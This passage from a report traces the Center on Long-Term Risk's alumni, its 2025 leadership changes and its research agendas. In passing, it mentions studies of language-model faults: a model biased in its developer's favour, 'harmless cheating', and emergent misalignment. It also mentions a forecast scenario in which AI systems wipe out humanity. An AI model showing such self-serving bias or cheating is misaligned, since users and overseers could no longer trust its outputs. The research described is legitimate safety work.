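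Nathaniel Sauerberg has taken the same idea a little further and has continued to write about SPIs with Oesterheld. Sauerberg has been a summer fellow at CLR, a visiting scholar at FOCAL and a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Sauerberg is now a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin.

In the summer of 2026, Sauerberg was the outside mentor of Ching Lam Choi, the only one of CLR's eight fellows who worked on SPIs. A former fellow had therefore taken the idea to another university and then helped train the next fellow to study it. This helps a small field survive, but SPI researchers from Texas who had never been to CLR would have been stronger evidence that the idea had spread.

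Clifton now makes grants at Macroscopic Ventures, and a grantmaker can support research on conflict without writing any of it. The effect would appear in other people's papers, perhaps years later, and few of those people would have a reason to cite Clifton.

### People who moved on to other subjects

Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best-known former CLR staff member. While there, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress published in 2021. Kokotajlo later led *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and, in the darker of its two endings, wipe out humanity.

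The method clearly carried over, since both works try to make the future concrete by describing it in short steps. CLR can therefore claim to have employed an influential forecaster at an important time. But forecasting was never central to CLR's work, and the disaster in *AI 2027* is extinction, not suffering on a vast scale. Kokotajlo's idea about commitment races is closer to CLR's main concerns. It reached the 2025 report through a chapter that Oesterheld co-led, though Kokotajlo is not among the report's 44 authors.

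Johannes Treutlein also moved to a different subject. Treutlein developed the bargaining model for ECL and, with some funding from CLR, worked on the paper about agents with different ideas of fairness. By 2026 Treutlein was at Truthful AI, where Treutlein and Jan Betley led the study that found one of Anthropic's models biased in the company's favour. Treutlein also helped write the paper on harmless cheating. Both papers are about faults in language models that any safety researcher might want to study, and neither continues the work on ECL. Treutlein's training at the edge of the group may well have helped, but the evidence shows only that a capable researcher found a new subject.

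### CLR's changes of leadership in 2025

After Clifton left CLR in January 2025, Mia Taylor became interim research director and Tristan Cook became managing director. Six months later, *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) announced that Taylor would leave at the end of August to become a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Cook was to lead CLR from then on.

Taylor expected to do more good by working on other priorities for the long-term future. According to a footnote, this was largely because Taylor does not share CLR's suffering-focused ethics. Taylor intended to stay in touch with the s-risk community and look for chances to help reduce s-risks, but s-risks would no longer be the main focus.

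This is unusually clear evidence about why somebody left. CLR has long maintained that people need not give suffering special weight to find its research worthwhile. Taylor's time there supports this, since it included leading CLR's research and writing some of its most visible work on language models. But the decision to leave also shows the limits of that argument, because people who value a good future as much as they fear a terrible one may agree that s-risks matter and still conclude that they would do better to work on something else. Althaus and Gloor's inequality predicts roughly this, since the case for working on s-risks gets weaker as a person gives more weight to happiness.

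CLR's research plans changed along with its leadership. In the summer of 2025, its two main lines of research were personas and "strategic readiness". Strategic readiness was meant to produce tools for deciding which measures would reduce s-risks and when to use them, because many measures that seem sensible could backfire. A year later, SPIs had replaced strategic readiness as the second line of research, and one of the eight summer fellows was working on broader questions of s-risk strategy.

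Some of the group's most experienced researchers had also written about how hard such decisions are. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, listed under 2025, Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé consider what altruists should do when they have no idea whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad. They develop ways to set those effects aside and decide based on the rest, and argue that this favours work on nearer problems over efforts to improve the long-term future.

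This conclusion is awkward for CLR because DiGiovanni's own case for prioritising s-risks starts from the premise that people can predictably influence the long-term future. The paper doesn't show that they can't, and a measure whose distant effects are clear enough could still pass the test. But the paper puts more pressure on CLR to find such measures. Three of the people who had done most to develop CLR's work on conflict co-wrote it.

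### Movement in both directions

People have also brought ideas and skills into the group. Kaj Sotala worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining what is now CLR, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Sotala on its podcast about Sotala's paper with Gloor. Listeners may have learned about s-risks from the interview without reading the paper, and citation indexes would not record that.

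Daniel Tan's career is even harder to reconcile with the view that ideas spread outward from CLR. Tan worked on the emergent misalignment paper elsewhere before joining CLR as a summer fellow. All three fellows who studied personas that summer, Tan, Anders Cairns Woodruff and Arun Jose, are among the inoculation prompting paper's seven authors. Newcomers therefore contributed much to CLR's most successful recent idea.

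Since May 2026 Tan has been on sabbatical with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, another AI safety organisation, and the move may become permanent. If Tan continues to develop inoculation prompting there, it will be a clear case of a person bringing an idea to a new organisation, but it will provide little evidence of whether concern for s-risks has spread.

CLR now trains more people than it could employ. In the first half of 2026 its researchers mentored 15 people on three projects through SPAR, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety. One project looked for patterns in how models behave in unfamiliar situations, another was to produce a benchmark for methods that teach a model some traits but not others, and the third tried to improve inoculation prompting. Most of the 15 will presumably take useful skills and some knowledge of CLR to jobs elsewhere, but they did not work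 on threats or bargaining with CLR. In June CLR also started a programme for research affiliates, who work independently on s-risk topics outside its main agendas.
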